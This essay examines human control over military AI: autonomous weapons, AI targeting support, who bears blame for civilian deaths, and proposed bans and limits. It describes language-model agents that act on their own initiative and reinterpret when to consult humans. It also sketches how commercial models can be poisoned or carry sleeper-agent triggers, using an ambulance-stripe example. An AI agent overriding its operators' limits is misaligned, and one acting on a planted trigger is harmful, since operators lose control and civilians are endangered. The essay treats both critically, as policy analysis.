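An invented mission shows what limits set before launch can and can't do. A battalion commander wants to stop enemy tanks from crossing a plain. She has a small aircraft that circles until its sensors detect a tank, then dives into the tank. Nobody can recall it after launch. She confines it to a rectangle of three kilometres by two, crossed by one closed road, between 2:00 and 3:00 a.m. It may attack only tanks. At 1:30 a reconnaissance drone shows six tanks and no civilians, and her legal adviser agrees that the attack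 is lawful.

If nothing changes, the aircraft destroys a tank, and a live operator would have added very little. The commander chose the enemy unit and judged the risk to civilians, so she can answer for both.

Now suppose that another unit has bombed a bridge to the north, so at 2:20 a bus carrying thirty evacuees takes the closed road and stops next to a tank. The aircraft's sensors correctly identify the tank, and the aircraft attacks. Thirty civilians are in the blast, even though the weapon has worked properly, the target is a military objective and the attack has stayed within every limit.

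Humanitarian law requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. In this case nobody notices, because nobody is watching. For Asaro, no human has judged the legitimacy of the attack that actually took place. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, tracking failed at 2:20, when the passengers became a decisive reason to stop and the weapon couldn't respond. Wood would probably say that the commander still controlled her weapon, even though she didn't control everything that followed. He compares such cases to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is firing, knowing that civilians might be inside.

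These philosophers could agree on every fact of the mission and still disagree about what "control" means. For the passengers, it matters more whether the commander could have foreseen the bus. If she knew about the bridge, she should have expected traffic to move south. If headquarters knew and didn't tell her, she made her judgement without information her own side had.

The time limit matters as much as the choice of target. Assume that a civilian vehicle strays onto this road at random, once every fifty hours on average. The chance that at least one appears during the one-hour mission is about 2 per cent. If the aircraft could stay up for a day, the chance would be 38 per cent. Repeating the short mission also raises the risk, to 55 per cent over forty missions. Even if the commander's judgement about a single night is sound, somebody else needs to judge the policy of flying forty missions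 separately.

A live operator with a video link could have seen the bus and called off the attack. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by the British defence researchers Boardman and McNeish, explains why armed forces can't always provide one. The enemy may jam the link, the weapon may have to react too fast, or there may be more weapons than people to supervise them. Boardman and McNeish write that control in advance may be the only feasible kind in such conditions.

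The commander could also have used an aircraft that breaks off if its sensors detect any other vehicle within 150 metres of the tank. This rule would have saved the passengers without anyone watching. It would also have cancelled attacks on tanks escorted by army lorries, so commanders would be tempted to switch it off. And it would protect only people whose presence somebody had foreseen, such as bus passengers, and not people hiding on foot in a ditch. Where the facts are likely to change in ways that no rule can cover, the remaining options are a live operator or no attack.

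### Legal judgement depends on context

Rosa Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law, argues in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that advance limits and last-minute approval can both fall short of what the law requires. She starts with a dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its language models for fully autonomous weapons. She thinks such a refusal may be ethically valuable but seems to treat a human who authorises the strike as the central safeguard.

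Her argument begins with humanitarian law, which requires people to make a qualitative assessment of the circumstances at the time when they decide whether a target is lawful. Civilians lose protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, so a man carrying ammunition to fighters at noon could be a lawful target then and a protected civilian later that day. A planner who defines targets in advance can't know whether he will be a lawful target when the weapon reaches him.

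Villar then argues that decision support can undermine judgement in another way. The software selects which features count as relevant and presents a finished target profile without the context an officer needs to interpret those features, so the officer's approval is not a legal assessment. Villar doesn't object to software that only displays sensor data, because people can still work out for themselves what is lawful.

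Her first argument is convincing for people and for objects whose use changes, such as the bus, but weaker for objects that are military by nature, such as warships. Wood could therefore accept much of it and confine autonomous weapons to stable settings. The strength of the argument about decision support depends on the system's design. An officer who can open the footage behind a profile, and has time to watch it, may recover some of the missing context.

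Villar also argues that armed forces turned to decision-support software to make controversial weapons look legitimate. Human approval can reassure the public more than it should, but that does not show why armed forces adopted the software. Villar herself notes that it is meant to help operators who have too much data.

### When software interprets the order

Limits set beforehand work only if they mean the same thing during the mission as they did at launch. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2026) argues that limits given to agents built on language models do not meet this condition. The language model in such an agent plans the steps towards a goal, uses tools such as sensors and databases, checks the results and repeats until it registers the goal as met. A commander might tell the agent that a hostage is on one of several trucks and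 ask it to find out which.

Davidovic identifies four features that make these agents attractive to armed forces but also displace human judgement. They act on their own initiative, so an agent can send another drone, or proceed at a lower confidence level, without asking anyone. They interpret their instructions, including those about when to consult a person. They divide a goal such as "maintain air superiority over sector 7" into smaller goals and reorder these as events unfold. Finally, they have a memory that changes later outputs, so an agent might raise the threat level of a quiet area because its radar pattern resembles one that preceded an ambush elsewhere.

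Davidovic proposes a modest minimum for human involvement: human judgement must be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened. An army often hits one target rather than another mainly because of how somebody combined sensor data and reports into a single picture. If an AI agent does that work, she argues, human judgement no longer explains the outcome well enough to meet even this minimum.

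One objection is that a person still makes the final decision. Davidovic answers by comparing this to a case in which a police officer tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor then charges an innocent man. We would explain the mistake by what the officer left out, not by the prosecutor's signature on the papers.

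The comparison shows that a signature can explain very little, but it doesn't clear the prosecutor of blame. If she had time to ask about an alibi and didn't, she shares the blame, as does an officer who could have checked the agent's sources but didn't. Commanders have also long relied on analysts to choose what they see, but human analysts can be asked about their choices.

Davidovic also rejects the reply that developers and testers exercise judgement beforehand. She says that their intentions are too remote from an outcome that depends on goals and memories the agent formed later. She also objects to the proposal that people supervise the agents live, because the volume and speed of the processing would require another AI system to do the supervising. People would then be judging whether the agents perform as expected, not whether a target is lawful.

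Wood's defence of advance control does not easily cover these agents. He excludes weapons that learn in the field, and an agent whose memory alters its behaviour raises a similar problem even if the underlying model stays the same. In the tank mission, the rectangle and the hour had fixed meanings. If the commander had told an agent to "keep the plain clear of armour", it might have extended the search to a nearby village where tanks could hide. Fixed boundaries that the language model can't reinterpret would prevent this error, but they wouldn't help if the agent had also compiled the information she used to set them.

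Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have gone in this direction. Anduril's Lattice software combines data from thousands of sensors, but she knows of no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy does call for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Days later, its Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

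### When human approval makes a system worse

Supporters of advance control also question having a person approve each step. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, points out that some systems work less well this way. Her examples include fast ship defences and groups of drones that change their behaviour as hundreds of them exchange data. If tests show that such a system is safer without step-by-step approval, safety can't be the reason for requiring it.

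Saying that a system "works better" can hide a choice about whose lives are at risk. Suppose a ship's defences, firing without human approval, shoot at 98 incoming missiles and, by mistake, at two civilian aircraft. An operator who must approve each shot stops both mistakes but hesitates too long over five missiles. She makes the ship less accurate, with five errors instead of two, but she saves everyone on the two aircraft and endangers her own crew. An operator who can only approve or reject shots cannot cause an attack that the system did not propose, so the only errors she can add are missed or delayed shots. Whether those are worse than the errors she prevents depends on what the missiles would hit.

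Davidovic also worries that developers design away the approver's disagreement. Armed forces test a system together with its operators, and if the operators wrongly distrust it, developers change the display or the training. In her example, testers reject correct identifications whenever an object that looks like a school bus is nearby. The developers remove this distracting information, and the testers then correctly agree with the software more often. This makes the system more accurate in the tests, but it also removes information the operator could have used to disagree, so she may not notice when the object really is a school bus.

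For similar reasons, Davidovic thinks that, if the information is equally good, picking one target is not significantly different morally from drawing a box around an area and describing the targets within it. This fits her later criticism of agents, because the person who draws the box chooses the description herself.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, extends this argument in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In his example, intelligence links a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one. Any rule they follow will let some attackers through or harm some innocent drivers, and Santoro thinks commanders and lawyers should settle this balance beforehand rather than leave it to a frightened soldier. He argues that if certain cues are regular enough to guide soldiers, engineers can build those cues into a model. If a situation is too new for a model trained on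 extensive data, he doubts that one person under pressure will do better. He would have operators watch for signs that the whole system is failing, rather than overrule individual decisions.

Santoro's claim is about an operator "with no more information than the system itself possesses". An operator who can telephone the checkpoint that searched the van ten minutes ago can get information the system lacks. The argument therefore supports removing approvers who have no such information, but it also supports giving them access to it.

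Ray Ramos, who led an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, opposes letting machines make these decisions in close ground combat. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives the example of a child crouching by a road, who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers infer intentions from the setting, while software compares pixels with learned patterns. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

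In August 2009, twenty hours into a battle in the mountains, Ramos authorised his men to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm where the enemy was. They engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. The case gives little support to the claim that people identify targets more accurately. It does support the claim that someone was there to answer for the mistake, since Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

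### Who takes the blame

Ramos could accept responsibility because the decision was his to make. Other people in the loop have much less power. Boardman and McNeish use the term "nominal human control" for arrangements that include a person mainly to satisfy a policy and give her little or no ability to affect the result. They also report six dimensions of control developed by a NATO research team. The table applies these to the commander in the tank mission and the officer in the bakery example.

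| Dimension of control | Commander who sets the limits | Officer who approves nominations |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Can change or cancel the mission | Can approve or refuse each target |
| Influence on the system | Sets area, time and target type, but can do nothing after launch | Can stop a strike, but can't change how the software nominates |
| Time | Hours of planning | Ninety seconds |
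| Understanding of the situation | A recent survey of the area | A score and one photograph |
| Understanding of the system | Knows its weaknesses, if the makers disclosed them | Little beyond the score |
| Ability to predict effects | Good for tanks, poor for passing civilians | Poor |

The commander has more control in most respects, even though her weapon runs unsupervised. But if both operations kill civilians, the officer is easier to blame, because her approval came last and the system recorded it.

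The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone is designed to collapse in a crash so that the people inside survive. Elish argued in 2019 that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human can take the moral and legal blame for a failure she had limited control over. This protects the system and the people who built it. Sparrow worried that nobody could fairly be blamed, but when somebody is blamed unfairly, as Elish describes, outsiders may think the problem of responsibility has been solved.

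The bakery case shows how this could happen. Engineers set the software's threshold low so that it would miss few rocket stores. A planner required each officer to clear forty nominations an hour, and the colonel in charge praised the shifts that cleared their lists. One officer approved the bakery, and investigators found her name beside the time of approval. The engineers met the contract's specification, the planner broke no rule, and the colonel can say that he relied on his officers to verify the targets, which this officer had signed a statement agreeing to do.

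Investigators could test how much the officer's decision mattered by giving ten other trained officers the same forty nominations and an hour each to review them. If nine of them also approve the bakery as a target, her inattention explains little. If seven of the ten recognise the bakery when they have fifteen minutes per target and a street directory, the quota and the missing directory explain much more. She may still bear some responsibility, for example if she knew that the reviews were meaningless and told nobody. But the people who set the quota had more power to prevent the strike.

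Military law has some means of holding these people responsible. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A colonel who knew that his officers were recklessly approving targets could be liable under this doctrine. But the doctrine requires an underlying crime, and an honest mistake by a hurried officer is usually not a crime.

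The doctrine fits autonomous weapons badly, because a weapon can't commit a crime that its commander should have prevented. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander committed a crime herself by launching the weapon. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, although some courts have accepted recklessness. The commander in the tank mission, who took care and did not know about the bus, would almost certainly be innocent.

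Several philosophers think armed forces can assign responsibility without a new legal theory. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility. Similarly, Santoro would apply military justice's distinctions between mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing to engineers and procurement officers. An engineer who ignored a known fault would then bear more responsibility than one who followed proper procedures. This would relieve the officer at the end of the chain more than adding another reviewer would, but only if investigators can find out what the engineers knew.

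Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Victims would then know who was responsible, and a general who had accepted that responsibility would have a strong reason to ask about testing. But if she couldn't ground the weapon or change its limits, she would merely have volunteered to take the blame for failures she had little power to prevent.

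A state is responsible for violations of humanitarian law by its armed forces and owes reparation for them, even if no court can identify a guilty soldier. This closes the responsibility gap in one sense, because some party is always responsible for an unlawful attack. It would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants a person to answer for the deaths. Victims often can't enforce their claim to reparation, because states generally have immunity in foreign courts for what their armed forces do in war.

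Not every civilian death involves a violation. If nobody on the commander's side could reasonably have foreseen that the bus would come, and they took all feasible precautions, the attack may have been lawful, in which case the state would owe the families no reparation under humanitarian law. But if headquarters knew that the bombed bridge would push traffic onto the commander's road and didn't warn her, the state may have failed in its duty of precaution even though she did nothing wrong.

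## Which harms remain when approval and explanation both work?

If a competent officer approved every strike, with enough time, outside evidence and the authority to refuse, and every output came with a faithful explanation, the bakery and the school in Minab would probably survive. But an officer who judges one target at a time doesn't decide how many targets there will be, whose phone records the army collects or whether her country goes to war, and those decisions can do harm even if she never makes a mistake.

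### More strikes, each of them approved

If software finds targets faster, an army can attack more of them. Suppose an army carries out 100 lawful strikes a week, each killing one civilian on average. New software finds four times as many targets, and its better estimates of who is nearby halve the deaths per strike. If the army carries out all 400 strikes, it kills 200 civilians a week instead of 100, even though it takes more care with each strike. Halving the deaths per strike lowers the total only if the army carries out fewer than twice as many strikes.

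Careful approval limits the number of strikes only while reviewers are scarce. An article on War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, the pace widely cited for the war with Iran, leave about 86 seconds per decision if decisions are made one at a time. An army that hires enough reviewers can examine each target carefully and still keep the same pace.

Hehir (2026) argues in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the law also overlooks cumulative harm. Armies judge proportionality strike by strike, so a strike that kills ten civilians may be lawful, and so may a thousand such strikes in a day. The law does require force used in self-defence to be proportionate overall, but an officer reviewing a strike on a single building doesn't weigh the whole campaign.

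Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) compares figures released by the American and Israeli militaries with earlier data, and finds that the two militaries hit more targets per day in the first days of the Iran campaign than were hit in any other campaign in recent decades. The Associated Press (2026) puts the rate at nearly double the average that Israel claimed for the first four days of its war in Gaza. It says Israel's extensive use of AI helped increase the pace, but says only that AI is "likely" feeding American target lists. It is unclear how much of the increase comes from software, because two air forces were attacking Iran at once.

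The war in Gaza suggests that policy matters at least as much as software. According to The New York Times' *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, Israel vastly expanded the set of targets, raised the number of civilians that officers could endanger in each attack, and removed a daily limit on the total. It fired nearly 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks, more than in the next eight months combined. The army presumably kept its software during those eight months, so software alone can't explain the early pace. On a few occasions, senior commanders approved strikes on Hamas leaders knowing that each would endanger more than 100 noncombatants, so a better explanation of the target would not have given them any information they needed.

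Before either war, Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, said similarly that the main driver of civilian harm "remains the use of explosive weapons in populated areas" (The Intercept, 2021). This is a good reason not to blame AI for every death in a heavily bombed city, but AI can also add to the bombing by supplying targets. Downey cites the +972 Magazine investigation of Gospel, which found that AI let the Israeli army "generate more potential targets than ever before". Without such software, an army that wants to bomb more may run out of targets, so the software makes permissive rules more destructive. A daily limit on the number of civilians endangered would apply whether people or software found the targets, but a rule requiring approval or explanation doesn't set one.

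### Data about everyone

In the earlier example of a city with 1,000,000 adults and 30,000 fighters, even if software named all the fighters and nobody else, the army would still have to collect data on the other 970,000 people, or about 32 for every fighter. Approval comes too late to prevent this collection, as does an explanation of which records raised a man's score. Careful review may even require more surveillance, because to tell whether a man is calling a fighter or his own brother, an officer has to find out who the brother is.

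In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, Viveros Álvarez (2024) warns that technology companies probably trained the models they sell to armed forces on personal data, perhaps including biometrics such as faces. The European Union's AI Act bans most real-time biometric identification by police in public places, but no comparable rule covers armed conflict. The states that drafted the 1949 Geneva Conventions did not have data in mind. Viveros Álvarez notes that human rights law still applies in war, and that an army may gather data long before a conflict and its use may affect people long after the conflict ends.

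Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, describe how commercial data could be used to select military targets. Companies collect personal data to sell advertising or answer searches. Developers scrape such data from the web or buy it from brokers, then use it to train foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Armed forces adapt these models for intelligence and targeting. A government that trains a model on brokers' data may also learn things it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Khlaaf and her co-authors are mainly arguing about what could happen. The systems in Gaza that they cite did use personal data but, as they acknowledge, were not foundation models.

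Surveillance can also save civilians. Analysts who watch a suspected rocket store for a day may see customers leaving with bread, and an army that collected no data would not know what it was attacking. This justifies watching the building more easily than keeping a permanent file on every resident. Armies intercepted calls long before AI, but people could listen to only a small share of them. If software can search every call, an army has more reason to record them all.

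### People as statistical profiles

In an earlier example, an accurate explanation divided a man's score into 0.45 for his phone calls and 0.35 for his changes of address. Some critics object to judging anyone's life this way, however accurate the numbers. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, argue that killing with autonomous weapons is always "systematic". In their account, a system sorts people into categories and suppresses individual differences that might show someone should not be a target. They extend the concern to "AI-infused killing more broadly", which would include decision support.

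They take the steps of their argument from the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied how people lose their inhibitions against mass violence. The first is authorisation, in which people defer to an authority, here a machine whose calculations seem neutral and superior. Routinisation then divides the killing into small procedural tasks, so there are fewer moments when anyone asks whether it is right. Dehumanisation strips the targets of their individuality and weakens the moral agency of the people who kill them.

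Renic and Schwarz find these processes in colonial wars, Nazi Germany, Vietnam and the American drone programme. In Vietnam, American commanders measured success by counting enemy bodies, which rewarded soldiers for treating anyone in peasant clothing as an enemy. An intelligence source said of the people targeted by drones, "They're just a 'selector' to an analyst." Renic and Schwarz deny that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide and accept that armies can use violence systematically without doing wrong.

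These cases show that people can kill in a routine, detached way without AI, but not how much AI adds. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) quote an account of work with systems like Maven, in which people authorise up to 80 targets an hour in a "rapid staccato of 'Accept, Accept, Accept.'" At that rate, each target gets 45 seconds, far from the careful approval this section assumes. An officer with an hour per target could ask who the man is and why he moved house, but the profile would still determine which men she asks about. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) builds on this work and warns of "moral deskilling", a loss of moral judgement through lack of practice.

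The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller rejects much of this criticism. Heller (2023) challenged objections to autonomous weapons based on their not being human, and Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, answered Schwarz and Renic directly. He points out that humanitarian law sorts people into categories, mostly by what others can see. An army may attack an enemy in uniform who has no intention of fighting, and a soldier who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. Heller calls this the law's "machine logic" and thinks its simplicity enables soldiers to comply. He accepts that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

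This is a good answer when the target is a uniformed soldier or a tank, but it is less convincing when software infers from a man's habits that he belongs to an armed group. A soldier knows his uniform makes him a target, and he can surrender, while a man whose calls and movements resemble a fighter's doesn't know which habits count against him, so he can't show that he is harmless.

### Easier wars and faster crises

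A government may be more willing to use force if it expects to lose few soldiers and win quickly. The American drone programme is the closest precedent. According to Renic and Schwarz, officials first justified it as a response to confirmed terrorists "at the highest level", but standards fell as strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms. People flew the drones and approved the strikes, but their approval didn't prevent standards from falling. However, Obama's account suggests that policy can restrain the use of a weapon that has become too easy to use. Drones may also have replaced invasions or heavier bombing that would have killed more people. There is no comparable evidence that AI has led a government to start a war it would otherwise have avoided.

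Software could make an existing crisis worse. Khlaaf and her co-authors cite simulations in which off-the-shelf foundation models often chose actions that encouraged escalation, in patterns that were hard to predict. Those models are at least two years old, and simulations in which models make the decisions are weak evidence about models that advise a careful person.

Careful people can also escalate a crisis. Suppose one of two rival navies in a strait moves a destroyer forward to protect a tanker. The other side's software flags this as a possible attack, and an officer who has read its accurate reasons approves switching on a targeting radar. The first navy's software detects the radar and recommends moving missiles, which another officer approves. Each officer has responded reasonably to what she knew, but within twenty minutes both ships are ready to fire. Each knew from an explanation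 why her own software had flagged a threat, but not what the other side intended.

Cold War crises could unfold this way without AI, since radars and missiles had already shortened the time for decisions. Better intelligence might also calm a crisis, for instance by showing that the destroyer is escorting a tanker. Approval helps if the officer is allowed to wait while her government contacts the other side, but much less if her orders require a response within five minutes.

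### Commercial models in military systems

Khlaaf and her co-authors also warn that armies that use commercial models take on the models' security weaknesses. Attackers can "poison" a model by planting false examples in the web data that its developers collect. They can also build in a "sleeper agent", a hidden behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger. People paid to rate a model's answers during training can deliberately give bad ratings.

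Suppose an enemy posts thousands of pictures of ambulances with a small yellow stripe, then paints the same stripe on its rocket launchers. A model trained on the pictures labels the launchers as ambulances. An officer might not notice, because the model works normally on everything else. If a faithful explanation highlights the stripe, she might discover the trick, so explanation can reduce this problem.

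Records could also help, if they exist. Khlaaf and her co-authors describe traceability as a core requirement for military systems. They say commercial foundation models don't meet it because nobody can fully trace the models' data or the people who worked on them. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". American forces have since used Anthropic's Claude within Maven. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that developers frequently build vulnerable models into their software without checking where the files came from or whether someone has altered them, and that some explicitly disable safeguards. The study covers general software, and armed forces may be stricter.

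The supplier can also cause problems. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that when a company alters its policies, updates its model or withdraws its service, it can change what an army is able to decide. The Pentagon treated Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed over limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Such limits can also prevent abuse. Routine updates may be harder for reviewers to deal with, because they can change the errors reviewers have learned to expect.

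Other states and armed groups can adapt the same commercial models, and American approval rules don't bind them. According to Khlaaf and her co-authors, attackers can extract training data or replicate a model by studying its outputs, so keeping its weights secret isn't enough to protect it. They suggest that armed forces may need separate models, but concede that these would still make errors and leak data. The commercial models would also stay on the market, so their spread is a reason to object more to how companies release them than to military use.

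### Evidence for humanitarian benefits

A machine that feels no anger may also lack the compassion or conscience that leads some soldiers to refuse an order to massacre civilians. Supporters of military AI, however, argue that it could make war less harmful to civilians. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wrote that autonomous weapons, "if properly designed, tested, and used", could improve compliance with humanitarian law. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines would not act from anger or frustration, and *War criminality* (2022), a paper by Article 36, which campaigns for limits on such weapons, quotes a summary of his view that they "wouldn't seek revenge".

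The best support for these hopes is the record of human error. Renic and Schwarz cite research that attributes close to half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan to people misidentifying targets. If software prevented 60 per cent of the casualties from misidentification and changed nothing else, civilian casualties per strike would fall by about 30 per cent. Total civilian casualties would then fall as long as the number of strikes rose by less than about 43 per cent.

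The evidence that software would prevent so many errors is weak. Schwarz and Renic examined two figures that Heller used in 2023. An accuracy of 94.78 per cent in recognising objects came from a company's own material, and "nearly 95%" for detecting weapons came from a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Schwarz and Renic call the belief that autonomous weapons will eventually outperform people morally "an article of faith".

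Heller agrees that companies' claims deserve scepticism, but says his argument doesn't depend on them. He would permit an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if the state that wants to use it proved that it complied with the law at least as well as human soldiers. He thinks weapons may meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in cities. He also argues that trainers can expose machines to more situations than they can soldiers, and needn't recreate the fear of death that distorts soldiers' decisions. His test is fair, but it compares performance in particular situations, so a weapon could pass it and still increase total deaths if armies used it much more often.

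The history of guided weapons shows that an army can become more efficient at striking without achieving its aim. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, report that precision munitions made up 8 per cent of American fire in the 1991 Gulf War, 29 per cent of NATO's in Kosovo and 68 per cent of American fire in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The precision strikes meant to kill senior leaders in Iraq failed to do so and killed more than 100 civilian bystanders. Unguided bombs might have killed more, so this doesn't show that precision was useless.

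AI might also improve oversight. The War on the Rocks article proposes, as a design goal, a second system that would challenge each targeting recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds, but it reports no trial of one. It also warns of a "triage trap", in which software decides which options a commander sees.

### Which safeguard reaches which harm?

The table assumes that each safeguard works as intended, so it shows the most each could do rather than how each performs in practice.

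| Harm | Approval | Explanation | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken strike | Reaches: a reviewer with outside evidence can refuse | Reaches in part: exposes bad grounds, but not missing facts | Reaches in part: helps prevent the next mistake |
| Excessive civilian harm in one strike | Reaches in part: a reviewer can refuse, but her superiors set the standard | Reaches in part: can show how software estimated the harm | Reaches in part: allows a comparison of expected and actual deaths |
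| Unaccountable harm | Reaches in part: names a person, who may have had little control | Reaches in part: can separate a data fault from a model fault | Reaches: shows who decided what, if investigators can see the records |
| Many more strikes | Reaches in part: slows the pace until the army adds reviewers | Does not reach: a thousand strikes can all have good explanations | Reaches in part: lets investigators add up the harm |
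| Mass surveillance | Does not reach: collection comes first | Does not reach: shows which data counted after the army has them | Reaches in part: can reveal misuse, but the records are more data |
| Treatment as a profile | Reaches in part: a reviewer can consider the individual | Reaches in part: exposes crude grounds, such as age or district | Does not reach: preserves the profile |
| Harm to data workers | Does not reach: their work is already over | Does not reach: describes the model, not the job | Reaches in part: can record who did the work and on what terms |
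| Easier recourse to force | Does not reach: leaders decide on war before anyone reviews a target | Does not reach: does not change the expected cost of war | Does not reach: records come after the decision |
| Faster escalation | Reaches in part: an officer can wait, if her orders allow it | Does not reach: does not show the other side's intentions | Does not reach: investigators read the records after the crisis |
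| Tampering with models | Reaches in part: a reviewer may notice an odd output | Reaches in part: may reveal a planted trigger | Reaches in part: can expose altered data or files |
| Spread of models | Does not reach: other users need no approval | Does not reach: a copied model works without one | Reaches in part: may show where a copy came from |

### What the research measures

The experiments on approval and explanation mostly concern the table's first row. They measure people's accuracy, trust and reliance on advice in individual decisions, and the faithfulness of individual explanations. This design lets researchers assign participants at random and check decisions against a known right answer. It also avoids lethal experiments, which, as Heller notes, psychologists may not conduct. But an experiment with a fixed number of rounds can't show whether faster review would lead an army to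 attack more targets.

An accuracy score also does not identify strikes that are lawful but unwise. According to War on the Rocks, British targeting doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser consider whether they should. In the article's hypothetical example, a commander responsible for scores of deaths is also in secret ceasefire talks. A strike on him could be correct by every measure used in the experiments and still prolong the war.

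Other researchers measure total harm. *Human Toll in Gaza* (Crawford, 2025) counts 68,123 people directly killed and 179,750 injured in Gaza and the West Bank between 7 October 2023 and 3 October 2025. Downey cites a study in *The Lancet* estimating that records could have understated deaths from injuries in Gaza by more than 40 per cent in the first nine months. Women, children and older people accounted for 59.1 per cent of those deaths.

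Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis* compares the opening weeks in Gaza with a decade of other campaigns. Reason's *The War in Gaza Is Far Worse Than You Thought* (2024) reports that the deadliest month for civilians in Airwars' records before October 2023 was March 2017, during the American-led campaign for Mosul. Children made up 9 per cent of casualties in Mosul and 36 per cent in Gaza in October 2023. These figures count civilian casualties, which the experiments omit, but they can't isolate the effect of AI because the campaigns also differed in their rules, weapons and populations.

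Casualty counts also leave out people whom an army watches but never attacks. To learn how surveillance affects them, researchers would have to ask them, for example, whether they have stopped phoning relatives or avoid clinics where fighters might also seek treatment.

Measuring AI's share of the harm would require records of which targets came from software. Researchers could then compare units that adopted the software early with units that adopted it later in the same war, counting strikes and total civilian deaths as well as errors. The United States may not have such records. Hehir writes that when pressed about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used.

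## What other measures are proposed?

Governments, campaigners and researchers have proposed measures that depend less on the officer reviewing individual targets. Some would forbid certain weapons or uses. Others would change what an army must prove before buying software, how fast it may strike or what it must record. Suppliers have also set their own limits, and Anthropic is in court with the Pentagon over the consequences.

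### Bans on unpredictable weapons and on targeting people

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This would address mistaken strikes and some of the harm for which nobody can be held accountable, because a commander who can foresee what her weapon will hit can fairly be held responsible for it. States that oppose new rules reply that humanitarian law already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker can't limit. But a ban would bind developers years before any attack, and nobody would have to prove that a particular strike was indiscriminate.

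Deciding how much unpredictability is too much is harder, since every weapon sometimes behaves in ways its users don't expect. A treaty that left the threshold to each state would add little to existing law. The treaty could instead set a test. For example, developers could be required to forecast, before a trial in unfamiliar terrain, how many tanks, lorries and tractors the weapon will attack. The weapon would fail if the results fell far outside the forecast.

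The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, which would end one form of killing by profile. The main objection, which follows from Heller's argument, is that a ban would lead to more civilian deaths if such a weapon proved better than soldiers at sparing civilians. Supporters can answer that nobody has shown this in close fighting in cities, where Heller thinks it may never be possible. The ban would not cover weapons that target cars, even though they kill whoever is inside. It also would not cover Lavender, which isn't an autonomous weapon because it only identifies people for others to attack.

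### Limits on target, area, time and number

For the autonomous weapons that stay legal, the ICRC and the December 2025 Geneva draft would limit the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. The tank mission showed how a short duration lowers the risk to passing civilians. A limit on engagements caps the damage even if the weapon fails unexpectedly. Suppose a commander expects six tanks on a plain, and a fault makes her weapons mistake tractors for tanks. If she has allowed six attacks, the weapons can destroy at most six tractors. Without that limit, they could keep attacking tractors until they ran out of munitions.

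Canada's objection that the right limits depend on context is most convincing for defence. A ship allowed to fire only twenty times could not defend itself against a twenty-first missile. However, a treaty could require commanders to set all four limits but let them choose the values. The ship could have a very high limit on shots if it fired only at objects flying low and fast towards it within a few kilometres. Commanders could satisfy such a rule by setting extremely loose limits, so they would also have to record and justify their choices.

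### A moratorium on AI in targeting

Neither the bans nor the limits reach software that only recommends targets. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for informal UN talks in June, concentrates on such software and leaves autonomous weapons to a separate treaty. With the Stop Killer Robots coalition, which has more than 300 member organisations, it calls on states to stop using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" and to disclose what part AI plays in their use of force. The moratorium would last until states ensure that:

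- systems that contribute to the use of force do not rely on unreliable data or data gathered in breach of human rights;
- people have meaningful control over all systems used in operations, at a speed and scale within their mental capacities;
- people make informed, deliberate decisions about life and death, and do not merely confirm a machine's;
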